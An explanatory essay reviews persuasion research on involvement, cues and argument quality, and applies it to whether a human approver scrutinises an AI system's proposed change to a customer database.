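# Stakes, personal involvement and attention to argument quality in persuasion research

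## Arguments, cues and the effort of thinking

Persuasion research, a branch of social psychology, studies how messages change people's evaluations of issues, products and proposals. Since about 1980, experimenters have reported that people weigh the quality of the arguments when an issue affects them personally and otherwise rely on *cues*. Cues are features, such as the source's expertise or the number of arguments, that can change whether people agree even if they don't examine the arguments.

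Suppose an engineer is using an AI system to work on her company's billing software. The system proposes a change to the live customer database and waits for her approval. It explains in one sentence that the change will merge duplicate customer records, which are slowing down the invoices. The change is useful if the records really are duplicates, but if some belong to two customers who share a name, people will lose their account histories, and perhaps nobody will notice for a week.

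An *approver* is a person who must allow or refuse an action that an AI system proposes, such as a change to a customer database. She might check the system's reasons against what she knows, asking how it decided that two records match and whether a backup exists. She might instead allow the change because the system has usually been right, which is *deference*, or because it is the thirtieth request of the afternoon and she has stopped reading them, which is *approval fatigue*. An optimist would expect her to examine the reasons when the *stakes*, the size of the consequences, are high. The persuasion experiments appear to support the optimist, but whether they do depends largely on why the people in them thought harder when they did.

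Two theories organise most of the evidence. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), who proposed a single-route rival to both, still credited them with inspiring most of the persuasion research of the time. The theories addressed conflicting findings. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) reports that nearly every variable researchers had studied increased persuasion in some experiments, reduced it in others and had no effect in the rest. Even an expert source, surely the most obvious aid to persuasion, had produced all three results. An older account, in which people change their minds by attending to a message, understanding it and remembering it, did little to explain these results. *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2008) notes that people can learn a message without changing their minds, or change their minds without learning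 it.

### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo assume that people want to hold correct attitudes but are unwilling or unable to work equally hard on all of them. They use *elaboration* to mean thinking about the arguments in the light of what one already knows, which can more plainly be called *scrutiny*. In their example, people hear the US Treasury Secretary argue for a tax reform. One listener goes to the library, consults tax lawyers and recalculates her own taxes under the new rules. Another favours the reform because of who proposed it, or rejects it because she opposes any tax rise.

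How carefully a person thinks about a message depends on both motivation and ability. Motivation covers her goals in reading, including whether the topic matters to her, whether she is responsible for the outcome and whether she enjoys thinking. Ability covers anything that lets her think or stops her, whether or not she intends it, such as knowledge of the subject, distraction or an unclear message. A motivated person without the ability wants to judge the arguments but cannot, and may have to fall back on something simple like the source's credibility. This complicates the optimist's case, because high stakes affect the engineer's motivation, not her knowledge of how the matching rule works, and even a capable reader can test little in a single sentence.

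Petty and Cacioppo describe two routes to persuasion. On the *central route*, a person changes her mind by judging the merits of the arguments, and on the *peripheral route* she changes it in response to a cue. The routes are the two ends of a continuum that runs from no thought about the arguments to full consideration of every one, and most real cases lie somewhere between. Petty and Cacioppo compare the routes to ways of taking a multiple-choice exam. A student who knows the material relates each answer to it. A student who does not know it, or does not care, reasons that "a" is seldom correct and that "c" has already come up twice. The second student may be thinking quite hard, but about exams in general. Similarly, a listener may work out that a speaker must be honest because he is arguing against his own interest. Petty and Cacioppo count both as peripheral, so a person can think hard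 without scrutinizing the arguments. An engineer, for example, might spend ten minutes recalling how reliable the system has been without considering whether these records match.

Cues carry more weight relative to arguments when people are less motivated or less able to scrutinise the arguments. Petty and Cacioppo add that attitudes formed through the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better. Durability hardly matters for a single click on "allow", but it might matter when an approver decides once to permit a whole class of actions.

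Thinking more does not guarantee thinking more fairly. Petty and Cacioppo contrast a couple choosing a mortgage, who want the best loan whichever bank offers it, with parents judging whether their children are delinquents. Both have good reason to think carefully, but the parents badly want one answer. An engineer whose release is late and who needs those invoices to go out is more like the parents.

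The model is less tidy about what counts as a cue, and deliberately so. The same feature can do different jobs, depending on how much a person is thinking already. Expertise is the feature that matters most for AI approvals, and Petty and Briñol trace it through the range:

- When a person is thinking little, expertise works as a cue. She agrees because an expert said so, whatever the arguments.
- When she is thinking a moderate amount, facts about the source can change how much more she thinks. People read a message more closely when they doubt that its source is trustworthy.
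- When she is thinking hard, a fact about the source can itself be an argument, if it bears on the merits. Petty and Briñol's case is an attractive person endorsing a beauty product, whose looks are some evidence that the product works.
- Under hard thinking, expertise can also bias the thoughts she has, above all when the arguments are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

Someone who only counts the reasons in a message agrees more when there are more of them, even if the added ones are weak. But adding weak reasons lowers agreement in someone who judges each reason, because that person notices they are weak.

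The system's name at the top of the request could influence the engineer in any of the ways that expertise can. If she knows that this system has merged duplicates correctly in hundreds of databases like hers, that record is a fair argument for allowing the change, and weighing it is part of scrutiny. If she knows only that the system is "very good", she has a cue. If she reads "will merge duplicate customer records" more charitably than she would have from a junior colleague, that is bias, and she is unlikely to notice it. Her screen probably makes the bias worse because she sees the name first, and Petty and Briñol report that information about a source biases thinking when it comes before the message.

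### The heuristic-systematic model

Shelly Chaiken developed the other theory in her doctoral work, published as *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980). *Systematic processing* is her term for scrutiny. *Heuristic processing* means applying a rule of thumb learned from experience, such as that experts are usually right, that people agree with people they like, or that what most others accept is probably sound. Such rules save effort but mislead more often than careful reading does, so Chaiken expected people to abandon them when being right matters more to them than saving effort. She thought this would happen when an opinion has important consequences for the person who holds it or for others, and gave jurors as an example of the latter. The engineer resembles a juror, since most of the harm from a bad merge would fall on customers. But the two experiments in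 that article varied what the topic meant for the readers themselves, so they did not test the effect of consequences for others.

Later versions replaced the weighing of accuracy against effort with something closer to a stopping rule. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, set out two principles. By the *least effort principle*, people prefer the cheaper way of reaching a judgment. By the *sufficiency principle*, they will spend more effort until they are as confident as they want to be. Call the confidence a person wants *T*, her *confidence threshold*, and the confidence she has *C*. Then:

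- while *C* < *T*, she keeps thinking, if she is able to;
- once *C* ≥ *T*, she stops.

A person tries rules of thumb first, because they take little effort. She scrutinizes the arguments only if those rules leave her confidence (*C*) below the level she wants (*T*), and she continues until the gap *T* − *C* closes or her capacity runs out. She may therefore think hard either because she wants to be very sure or because she is currently very unsure.

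High stakes plausibly raise *T*. Trust in the source raises *C* before she has considered any argument. Some invented numbers, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how these two effects can offset each other.

| Request | Threshold *T* | Confidence from the source alone, *C* | Gap left for scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a help page, unfamiliar system | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Change the live database, unfamiliar system | 90 | 40 | 50 |
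| Change the live database, trusted system | 90 | 85 | 5 |

With the same unfamiliar system, higher stakes widen the gap between threshold and confidence from 20 to 50, as the optimist expects. With the trusted system, the gap shrinks to 5, so the engineer has less reason to examine a change to the customer database than the rewording of a help page. Scrutiny grows with the stakes only if the threshold rises by more than confidence does, and with the trusted system the threshold rose by 30 points and confidence by 45. High stakes and a trusted system could plausibly occur together, because a company will probably give the system it trusts most access to its live data.

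The theory does not specify these numbers, and two of the steps are open to doubt. First, high stakes may not raise the engineer's threshold if she has no personal stake in the outcome. Psychologists distinguish the size of the consequences from *involvement*, the motivation that comes from a link to one's own self, goals or values, and they recognize several kinds of involvement. Second, trust may give her less confidence as the stakes rise. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe students who gave more weight to a poll of 1,000 students than to a poll of ten when a proposed exam rule would apply to them, while students the rule would not affect treated the two polls alike. People who care more may be more selective about the shortcuts they use. That would help the engineer if the system's good reputation were undeserved and she could find that out, but not if the reputation were generally deserved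 and the system were wrong this once.

Chaiken and Ledgerwood also allow for motives other than accuracy. A person may want to defend a view she already holds or to get along with others, and either motive can make her think hard but selectively. An engineer whose manager has championed the AI system may well look for reasons to say yes.

### Where the two models part

Chaiken and Ledgerwood say the theories differ on whether both kinds of processing can happen at once. They read the elaboration likelihood model as making the two routes mutually exclusive, whereas in their own model a person can apply a rule of thumb and scrutinise the arguments at the same time. This is slightly unfair to Petty and Cacioppo, who describe a continuum on which cues become *relatively* less important as people think harder. The remaining disagreement is about how a cue affects someone who is already thinking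 hard.

The heuristic-systematic model allows three outcomes. If the arguments contradict the cue, scrutiny can override it (*attenuation*). If the arguments and cue support the same conclusion, each separately increases the person's agreement (*additivity*). If the arguments are ambiguous, the cue affects how the person interprets them (*bias*). Petty and Cacioppo's scheme also allows for bias, so the two theories nearly agree about ambiguous arguments. A one-sentence justification for a database change will often be ambiguous.

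The elaboration likelihood model and the heuristic-systematic model differ on how stakes affect thinking. Petty and Cacioppo assume that people put more work into judging a message when being right about it matters more, limited mainly by their ability to do so. The heuristic-systematic model's sufficiency principle adds another limit, because people who already feel sure enough have no reason to keep thinking, however important the matter. The elaboration likelihood model also allows trust in a source to reduce how much people think, but Petty and Briñol place that effect at moderate levels of thinking. The heuristic-systematic model therefore gives clearer grounds for expecting that people may stop thinking early even when the stakes are highest.

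### Telling scrutiny from agreement

Agreement alone does not show whether a person examined the reasons. An engineer who approves a change may have checked it and found it sound, or approved it without checking.

Experimenters get round this by giving some people strong arguments for a proposal and others weak arguments for the same one. They sort the arguments beforehand, usually by the thoughts they provoke. Petty and Briñol explain that strong and weak arguments can affect people differently only if people attend to them and think about them. Attentive readers find more to like in a strong message and more to object to in a weak one, while readers who skim respond to both in much the same way. Scrutiny is therefore measured by *sensitivity to argument quality*, which is agreement among people who received strong arguments minus agreement among people who received weak ones. To test whether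 involvement increases scrutiny, experimenters vary involvement as well, which makes four groups. The percentages below are invented.

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Strong minus weak | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low involvement | 62% | 56% | 6 points | 59% |
| High involvement | 76% | 40% | 36 points | 58% |

The gap between strong and weak arguments is six times as wide in the second row, although average agreement hardly differs between the rows. An experimenter who looked only at the averages in the last column would conclude that involvement has no effect. The table also suggests how earlier researchers could have contradicted one another about involvement. It seems to make people easier to persuade in a study that uses only strong arguments (62% to 76%) and harder to persuade in one that uses only weak arguments (56% to 40%).

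A cue has a different effect. If an expert's name added ten points in both low-involvement cells, agreement would rise to 72% and 66%, and the gap between them would stay at six points. The name would have persuaded people without making them read more closely. But biased thinking can also push both cells the same way, so a shift in agreement does not by itself show whether a cue or biased thinking caused it. Experimenters therefore collect other evidence of what people were thinking. Chaiken gave her subjects three minutes to list their thoughts, had them write down every argument they could recall, and timed their reading without telling them.

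The gap in persuasion between strong and weak arguments reflects scrutiny only when that scrutiny succeeds, so people who try hard to judge an argument but lack the knowledge to tell a good one from a bad one will show no gap. The gap will also be small, however carefully people think about the arguments, if nearly everyone agrees with the message in every experimental condition.

A test of whether people attend to argument quality needs weak arguments as well as strong ones. Suppose a company's log shows that an engineer allowed 97 of the last 100 requests she reviewed. She could have that record if she read every request carefully and 97 deserved to pass, or if she read almost none. To find out which, someone would have to add some requests with poor reasons and compare how often she refused those with how often she refused the rest.

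## Experiments that varied involvement, argument quality and cues

To test whether people read more closely when an issue affects them, an experimenter needs two groups that differ only in how much it affects them. Many early studies compared people who already cared about an issue with people who did not. But those who care usually also know more about the issue and hold stronger opinions on it, and either could explain a difference between the groups. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), credit Apsler and Sears with an ingenious way to avoid this problem. In 1968 Apsler and Sears told some students that a change to university rules would take effect while they were still enrolled, and told others that the same change would take effect after they had graduated.

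The leading theory of the 1960s held that involvement makes people harder to persuade, because the more they care, the more positions they find unacceptable. In 1979 Petty and Cacioppo got results that did not fit this theory. As Chaiken describes them, involvement made a message more persuasive when its arguments were strong and less persuasive when they were weak. This supports half of the general claim, that argument quality matters more to people who care more. The other half, that people who care less rely more on cues, had some support from studies in 1969 and 1970, in which a credible source had more influence on uninvolved people. The most direct test varies involvement, argument quality and a cue in a single experiment, which Petty and Cacioppo did with Rachel Goldman.

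### An exam next year or in ten years

For *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman recruited 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. To hide that the study was about persuasion, they told the students that the new chancellor wanted ideas for policy changes, that several groups had recorded proposals for campus radio, and that the psychology department was helping to rate the tapes for broadcast quality. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and heard one tape over headphones. On every tape the same man argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate.

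The experimenters varied three things:

- **Involvement.** Half the students read that the changes would take effect the following year, and half that they would take effect in ten years.
- **Argument quality.** Half heard eight strong arguments and half heard eight weak ones, in messages of equal length. The strong arguments relied on statistics and other data, such as a claim that these exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak ones relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. In a pretest the strong arguments had drawn mainly favourable thoughts and the weak ones mainly objections.
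- **The source.** Half read that the tape came from a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a report by a class at a local high school.

Afterwards the students rated the exam proposal. The scores below are standardised, so 0 is the average rating and 1 is roughly one standard deviation above it. A standard deviation is a typical distance between one student's rating and the average.

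| | Expert source, strong arguments | Expert source, weak arguments | Non-expert source, strong arguments | Non-expert source, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam next year (high involvement) | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years (low involvement) | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

A control group of 18 students, who gave their opinions without hearing a tape, averaged −0.18.

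Among the next-year students, the two strong-argument groups average about 0.63 and the two weak-argument groups −0.48, a gap of 1.1. The other gaps are calculated the same way, with each group weighted equally.

| | Strong minus weak arguments | Expert minus non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| High involvement | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Low involvement | 0.3 | 0.7 |

So students who might have to sit the exam responded to the arguments and hardly at all to the source, while students who would have left long before it began responded more to the source. Both shifts between the rows were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce differences that large less than one time in twenty. The result was fairly clear for argument quality (p < .02) but barely met that threshold for expertise. The 145 students were spread over eight groups of about 18, so a few different answers could have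 made the expertise result non-significant.

Among the individual groups, the source had its largest effect on ten-year students who heard weak arguments and had little reason to care. They scored 0.25 if they believed the commission had written the arguments and −0.64 if they believed a high-school class had. Ten-year students who thought the tape came from the high school scored somewhat higher after strong arguments (−0.12) than after weak ones (−0.64), but with so few students that gap was not statistically reliable.

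The expertise cue was fairly weak. On an 11-point scale, students rated the author's qualifications at 6.8 when he supposedly wrote for the commission and 5.7 when he supposedly wrote for the high-school class. The same rating varied much more with the arguments, from 4.9 for weak ones to 7.6 for strong ones. The next-year students may have ignored the source partly because it did little to impress them, and they might not have ignored one they trusted deeply. The ratings also suggest that an approver who reads a persuasive reason for one change may think better of the system that wrote it and bring that opinion to the next request.

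Only the two groups of next-year students who heard strong arguments agreed with the proposal reliably more than the control group did. The two groups who heard weak arguments from the high-school class scored −0.58 and −0.64, which was below the control group, though not reliably. Petty and colleagues speculate that these similar scores had different causes, with the next-year students rejecting the arguments and the ten-year students rejecting the source. The control group is the weakest part of the study because its members answered about two years after everyone else. The experimenters checked it against a small survey from the time of the main experiment and found no significant change in opinion, and the comparisons between the eight groups don't depend on the control group.

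Students also had four minutes to write down every argument they could remember. On average, they recalled 4.2 of the eight strong arguments and 3.2 of the weak ones, and the next-year students recalled no more than the ten-year students. Recall was nearly unrelated to agreement, with a correlation of .05 among students who heard strong arguments and −.09 among those who heard weak ones. The next-year students seem to have differed in that they judged the arguments. If a company tested its engineers by asking them to repeat the reasons in a request, it would learn that they had read the request but little about whether they had weighed the reasons.

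People who care about an issue in daily life have often thought about it before, which makes new arguments easier to judge. The experiment removed most of that advantage because students in both groups started with the same knowledge of comprehensive exams. Petty and colleagues therefore attribute the effect mainly to motivation, though they acknowledge that linking a topic to oneself may also make its implications easier to see.

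In a companion experiment, phrasing some of a message's points as rhetorical questions made uninvolved people think more about the message, but it disrupted the thinking of involved people, who were already thinking about it. A prompt such as "Are you sure this is safe?" could plausibly do the same, making an engineer who is skimming think more and interrupting one who is halfway through checking.

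The date of the exam changed who would have to take it, but not its difficulty or the size of its consequences. In the ten-year condition, the policy would have burdened later students as heavily as it would have burdened current students in the next-year condition, yet the listeners still relied on the source. In the terms used here, the experimenters varied involvement and held the stakes roughly constant. The engineer deciding about the customer database is in some ways closer to the students in the ten-year condition, since other people would lose their account histories.

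### Counting the arguments

A year earlier, Chaiken had varied the number of arguments rather than their quality. In her first experiment, students expected to return for a second session, where they would be interviewed about a topic and discuss it in a group. They read an interview with a university administrator who began by either praising undergraduates as responsible and mature or complaining that they were the opposite, and then gave two or six arguments for a position. Some students expected to discuss the topic he addressed, and others expected to discuss a different one. The figures show how far each group moved towards the administrator's position on a 15-point scale.

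| | Likable, six arguments | Likable, two arguments | Unlikable, six arguments | Unlikable, two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic they would discuss (high involvement) | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| Different topic (low involvement) | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Four extra arguments added about 1.7 points among involved students and 0.8 among the others, while a likable administrator added about 0.6 and 1.4 points respectively. Involved students also spent longer reading and remembered more of the arguments. These results fit the theory, but the evidence that involvement changed the effects of arguments and likability is weak. The number of arguments had a reliable effect only on the involved students, and likability only on the uninvolved, but an effect can be reliable in one group and unreliable in another without differing between them. When Chaiken tested the differences directly,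 the p values were .24 and .25, which means that chance alone would produce gaps at least that large about one time in four.

Her second experiment did find a reliable difference. Eighty students read a speech in favour of a three-term academic year, which some were told the university might adopt in 1981 and others in 1985. They read either five arguments from an unlikable speaker or one from a likable speaker. Students given the later date changed their opinions more after the likable speaker's single argument (4.68 points against 2.18). Those given the earlier date changed slightly more after the five arguments (3.73 against 2.78), but this difference was not reliable. Because the five arguments always came from the unlikable speaker, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the speaker.

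In Chaiken's first experiment, involved students who read only two arguments changed their opinions by 2.20 points when the administrator was likable and 0.48 points when the administrator was unlikable. Among those who read six arguments, the unlikable administrator was slightly more persuasive. In the second experiment, involved students who had read a single argument from a likable speaker were the most likely to say that they generally agree with people they like. Chaiken tentatively suggests that one argument gave them too little to judge, so they also relied on the speaker. An older study she cites found that a speaker's credibility mattered only when the message offered little evidence. If Chaiken is right, an engineer who cares a great deal about the customer database may still rely on the system's reputation, because a one-sentence request gives her almost nothing else to weigh.

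Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can itself be a cue. A person can notice that a speaker has given six reasons without considering any of them, and may want to be on the side with more reasons. On that reading, uninvolved students in Chaiken's first experiment responded to a cue about the speaker and involved students to a cue about the message, and neither group needed to think about the arguments. The exam experiment therefore used eight arguments in every version, which prevented listeners from using the number as a cue but did not test the objection.

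Petty and Cacioppo tested it in 1984 by varying the number and quality of arguments independently. The proposal was again a graduation exam, starting next year or in ten years, and the message gave three or nine arguments, either strong or weak. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) reports that readers who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three. A Japanese summary of the experiment, *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality and the number of arguments"), describes the results in more detail. Readers whom the exam would not affect responded to the number of arguments but not their quality. Readers whom it would affect responded to quality, and extra arguments increased their agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak.

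This fits the elaboration likelihood model's contrast between people who count reasons and people who judge them. Suppose that a reader who counts adds one point for every argument, and that a reader who judges adds a point for a strong one and subtracts a point for a weak one. (The scoring is invented, and real readers are not so regular.)

| | Three strong | Nine strong | Three weak | Nine weak |
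|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader who counts | +3 | +9 | +3 | +9 |
| Reader who judges | +3 | +9 | −3 | −9 |

Readers who evaluate the arguments agree less as the list of weak arguments grows, because the experimenters chose weak arguments that made people object, and a longer list gives them more to object to.

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo imagine a cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to prefer one brand. A teenager who doesn't smoke might like the brand slightly more because there are so many reasons, whereas an older smoker worried about her health would check the reasons for information about tar. An AI system can add reasons to a request with almost no effort. If the request to merge customer records came with nine bullet points, including that merging is common practice and that the new table would be tidier, an engineer skimming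 it might feel reassured by the length of the list. An engineer who read it properly would notice that the list left out how the system knew that two records belonged to the same customer.

### A free razor

Petty and Cacioppo also tested whether the pattern held for products and advertisements. Their first attempt, a 1980 experiment with a shampoo, partly confirmed it. The quality of the arguments mattered more to people who could soon buy the shampoo locally, but the good looks of the people in the advertisement mattered equally to everyone. They decided afterwards that the models' hair had probably served as an argument for the shampoo.

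For the next experiment, Petty and colleagues needed a cue unrelated to the product's merits. They invented a disposable razor called Edge and showed its advertisement to 160 students, 20 in each of eight groups, in a booklet with eleven others. Some students saw famous golf and tennis players endorse the razor, and others saw ordinary-looking residents of Bakersfield, California, endorse it. Pretests had shown that most people thought fame irrelevant to a razor's quality, although they liked the athletes more.

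The strong and weak versions of the advertisement each made five claims. The strong version said, among other things, that the handle would not slip and that the blade gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak version's claims included that the razor floats in water and comes in various colours. Students in the high-involvement groups learned that they would choose a brand of disposable razor as a gift, and that Edge would soon be on trial sale in their city. Students in the low-involvement groups learned that they would choose a brand of toothpaste, and that Edge was on trial only on the East Coast. The table gives their ratings of the razor, on a scale from −4 to +4.

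| | Celebrities, strong claims | Celebrities, weak claims | Ordinary people, strong claims | Ordinary people, weak claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a razor (high involvement) | 1.80 | −1.36 | 1.98 | −1.10 |
| Choosing toothpaste (low involvement) | 1.85 | 1.21 | 0.96 | −0.12 |

The razor's rating was about 3.1 points higher with strong claims than with weak ones among students who would choose a razor, and 0.9 points higher among those who would choose toothpaste. Celebrities raised the rating by 1.1 points in the toothpaste group and lowered it by 0.2 in the razor group. The evidence that involvement changed the effect of argument quality is much stronger here than in the exam experiment (p < .0001), and the evidence that it changed the effect of the cue is a little stronger (p < .02). The 0.9-point difference was also reliable, so people with no particular interest in razors still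 noticed, to some extent, that one set of claims was better, as expected if scrutiny is a matter of degree.

Students also said how likely they would be to buy the razor. Strong claims raised that likelihood, especially among those choosing a razor. The celebrities made some students like the razor more but had no reliable effect on how likely they were to buy it. So a cue may change what people think of a thing without changing what they plan to do about it. This is mildly reassuring about approvals, which are decisions rather than opinions, but the students only reported an intention and never had to spend money.

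The evidence that the razor group thought harder is less direct. Students asked to list their thoughts about the advertisement listed barely more than one on average, and neither involvement nor the quality of the claims affected the lists. Petty and colleagues attribute this to the timing, since students listed their thoughts only after looking at all twelve advertisements. Involvement helped students remember the brand's name, which 60% of the razor group recalled, compared with 42% of the toothpaste group. It did not help them remember the claims, of which the average student could repeat 1.75 out of five. The evidence for greater scrutiny is therefore the gap in ratings between strong and weak claims.

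That gap is easier to produce when the weak claims are as poor as these. A reader needs no special knowledge to see that floating in water is a bad reason to buy a razor. Engineers most need to catch unsound reasons that sound technical and relevant but are false, such as a claim that a matching email address proves two records belong to the same person. The strong and weak messages in this line of research may also differ in ways other than strength, a criticism that *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* develops.

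Students who were about to choose a free disposable razor were more than three times as sensitive to argument quality as those who were not, though a bad choice would have meant only a few poor shaves. Large consequences therefore can't have made them read closely. They were going to make the choice themselves and live with the result. The engineer is also about to make a choice, which gives the optimist's view some support, but other people will live with most of the consequences.

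### A stranger at the copying machine

An older field experiment suggests, though weakly, that people attend to the content of a reason only when a request is large. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had an experimenter approach 120 people at a university copying machine and ask to go first, giving no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). When the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, so the favour was small, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. The empty reason thus worked as well as the real one for a small favour and no better than none for a large one. But the 42% was ten people out of 24, against six out of 25 in each of the other two groups,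 and the difference fell short of the usual statistical standard (p between .05 and .10). The size of the favour was also not fully randomised, since it depended partly on how many pages people had brought, and someone with two pages to copy may be in more of a hurry than someone with thirty. The experiment did not test argument quality, because the researchers used one example of each kind of reason, did not pretest how convincing people found them and did not measure what people were thinking. Langer and colleagues concede that people may have had their minds on something else. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counts 1,514 citations of the study, some of them quite unsceptical, although four follow-up studies in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) had already used the same kind of request to examine whether people who agree to it are being thoughtless.

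## What "argument quality" means in these experiments

Petty and Cacioppo used readers' reactions to decide which arguments were strong. They gathered many arguments for one proposal and had students think about them. They called an argument strong if it drew mainly favourable thoughts and weak if it drew mainly objections. Petty and colleagues also checked that pretest readers found the strong and weak messages equally easy to follow, so that a weak message would not fail just because it was confusing.

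One of the strong arguments for the graduation exam describes a five-year study at Duke University. Undergraduates' average grades rose by 31% after Duke introduced the exam, compared with 8% at similar universities without one. The speaker infers that the exam makes students work harder and lecturers teach better, and that other universities could probably expect the same. One of the weak arguments for the exam is that it would make students more anxious. Students in the 1981 experiment heard arguments of this kind and rated their quality on an 11-point scale, giving the strong ones 8.9 and the weak ones 4.5.

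The pretest measures only how readers react. The students had no way to check the Duke figures, so the argument would have counted as strong even if Duke had never run such a study.

### Is the finding circular?

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, objected in a 1990 book on persuasion that if "strong" means "convincing to people who think about it", then the finding that strong arguments convince people who think about them is true by definition. He compared it to the report that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried", a line quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002). He added that the theory's failures could always be explained away. If strong arguments did no better than weak ones among people who were supposed to be thinking hard, researchers could conclude that the arguments were badly chosen or that people weren't thinking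 hard.

The usual reply is that the strong and weak messages are a tool for detecting scrutiny, not a theory of good reasons. An eye chart works in a similar way. Its letters are ones that people with good sight can read, so it is no discovery that they can read them, but the chart can still show whether dim light makes reading harder. Likewise, the definition of a strong argument doesn't mention the date of the exam, so the students who might have to sit it could have turned out no more sensitive to argument quality than the others, and that part of the finding is not circular. O'Keefe's worry about failed experiments remains, though, unless the experimenter has separate evidence of how hard people were thinking.

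The reply also limits what anyone can conclude from the exam experiments, which do not explain what makes a reason good, any more than an eye chart explains what makes a letter legible. Areni, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, complains that researchers have treated argument quality as an "expedient methodological tool" and have rarely asked why some arguments work better than others. The optimist about AI approvals needs an answer to that question, because he expects the engineer to respond to good reasons and not merely to whatever other careful readers find convincing. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, took comfort from the same research because he thought it showed that the better argument does sometimes win. It shows this only if the strong arguments are better by some standard other than the pretest.

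### Desirable consequences and likely ones

Areni and Lutz, in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (1988), split argument quality into two parts. An argument of the exam type claims that a proposal will have some consequence. *Valence* is how desirable the audience finds that consequence, and *strength* is how likely the argument makes the proposal seem to cause it. (The "strong" in "strong arguments" is broader and covers both parts.) For the claim that studying harder raises grades, valence is how much people want higher grades, and strength is how likely studying harder seems to raise them.

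Areni and Lutz borrowed from a theory by Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, in which a person's attitude to a proposal is a sum over its expected consequences:

*attitude* = *b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ + …

Here *b* is how likely a consequence seems, and *e* is how good or bad it would be. An example with invented numbers shows why the two behave differently.

| Argument for the exam | Likelihood *b* | Desirability *e* | Contribution *b* × *e* |
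|---|---|---|---|
| Higher starting salaries, good evidence | 0.8 | +3 | +2.4 |
| Higher starting salaries, poor evidence | 0.2 | +3 | +0.6 |
| More anxious students, good evidence | 0.8 | −2 | −1.6 |

On this model, poor evidence reduces an argument's force towards zero, but only an undesirable consequence turns it into an objection. Experimenters who look for arguments that provoke objections will therefore tend to choose ones with undesirable consequences. When Areni and Lutz had people judge the likelihood and the desirability in the classic exam arguments, the strong and weak ones differed only in desirability. The problem extends beyond the exam. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) examines weak arguments from published studies and finds some whose consequences were merely less attractive, some whose consequences were irrelevant to the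 readers, and some that amounted to arguments against the proposal. People who reject such arguments have noticed what the proposal would do, which takes fairly little scrutiny.

Argument quality can also be defined by criteria that don't depend on anyone's reaction. For the 2002 paper, two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, assessed eighteen of the classic exam arguments with a checklist of questions. They asked, for instance, whether anything else could explain the higher grades at Duke, and thought it could, since students facing the exam might stop spending time on irrelevant subjects. Overall, 3% of the answers about the strong arguments were unfavourable, compared with 25% for the weak ones. The weak arguments did worse on both desirability (11% unfavourable answers against none) and likelihood (15% against 3%).

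So the optimist gets some support, because the arguments that convinced students were also better by an independent standard. But the judges found flaws in the evidence that Areni and Lutz's participants had apparently missed. To test whether ordinary readers miss such flaws, the researchers wrote new arguments for an oral graduation exam and varied only how well the evidence supported them. All the readers learned that the exam had the same three benefits. The flawed versions differed as follows:

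- **Grades.** Grades had risen by 34% after one university introduced the exam, but the same university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period.
- **Teaching.** The evidence that the exam improved teachers came from a teacher, where the sounder version cited the education ministry.
- **Salaries.** The evidence of higher salaries for university graduates came from a single hotel and catering school, where the sounder version cited two universities.

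Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read one version or the other. Half read that the exam would start at their own university the following year, and half that it would start at Leiden in about ten years. The flaws made no detectable difference to their attitudes in either case. But with only 15 students in each group, anything short of a large effect could have gone undetected, so the thoughts the students listed are better evidence. Only two of the 302 thoughts mentioned a flaw. Almost none of the students wrote that the tutorials could explain the grades, even though half of them were reading about an exam they might have to take.

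Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, tested all eight combinations of high or low valence, strength and reader involvement. Texts with more desirable consequences (high valence) persuaded people more, but texts with better evidence (high strength) did not. Involvement changed neither result. They argue that flaws in strength are harder for a reader to see than flaws in valence.

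Involvement made no difference even to valence, which is awkward for the elaboration likelihood model because it predicts that involved readers will respond more to a difference they can see. A defender could say that the involved readers were not involved enough, but this is the excuse O'Keefe complained about. The result about evidence fits the 2002 experiment and Areni and Lutz's earlier suggestion that judging probability and logic takes more motivation and ability than judging whether a consequence is welcome.

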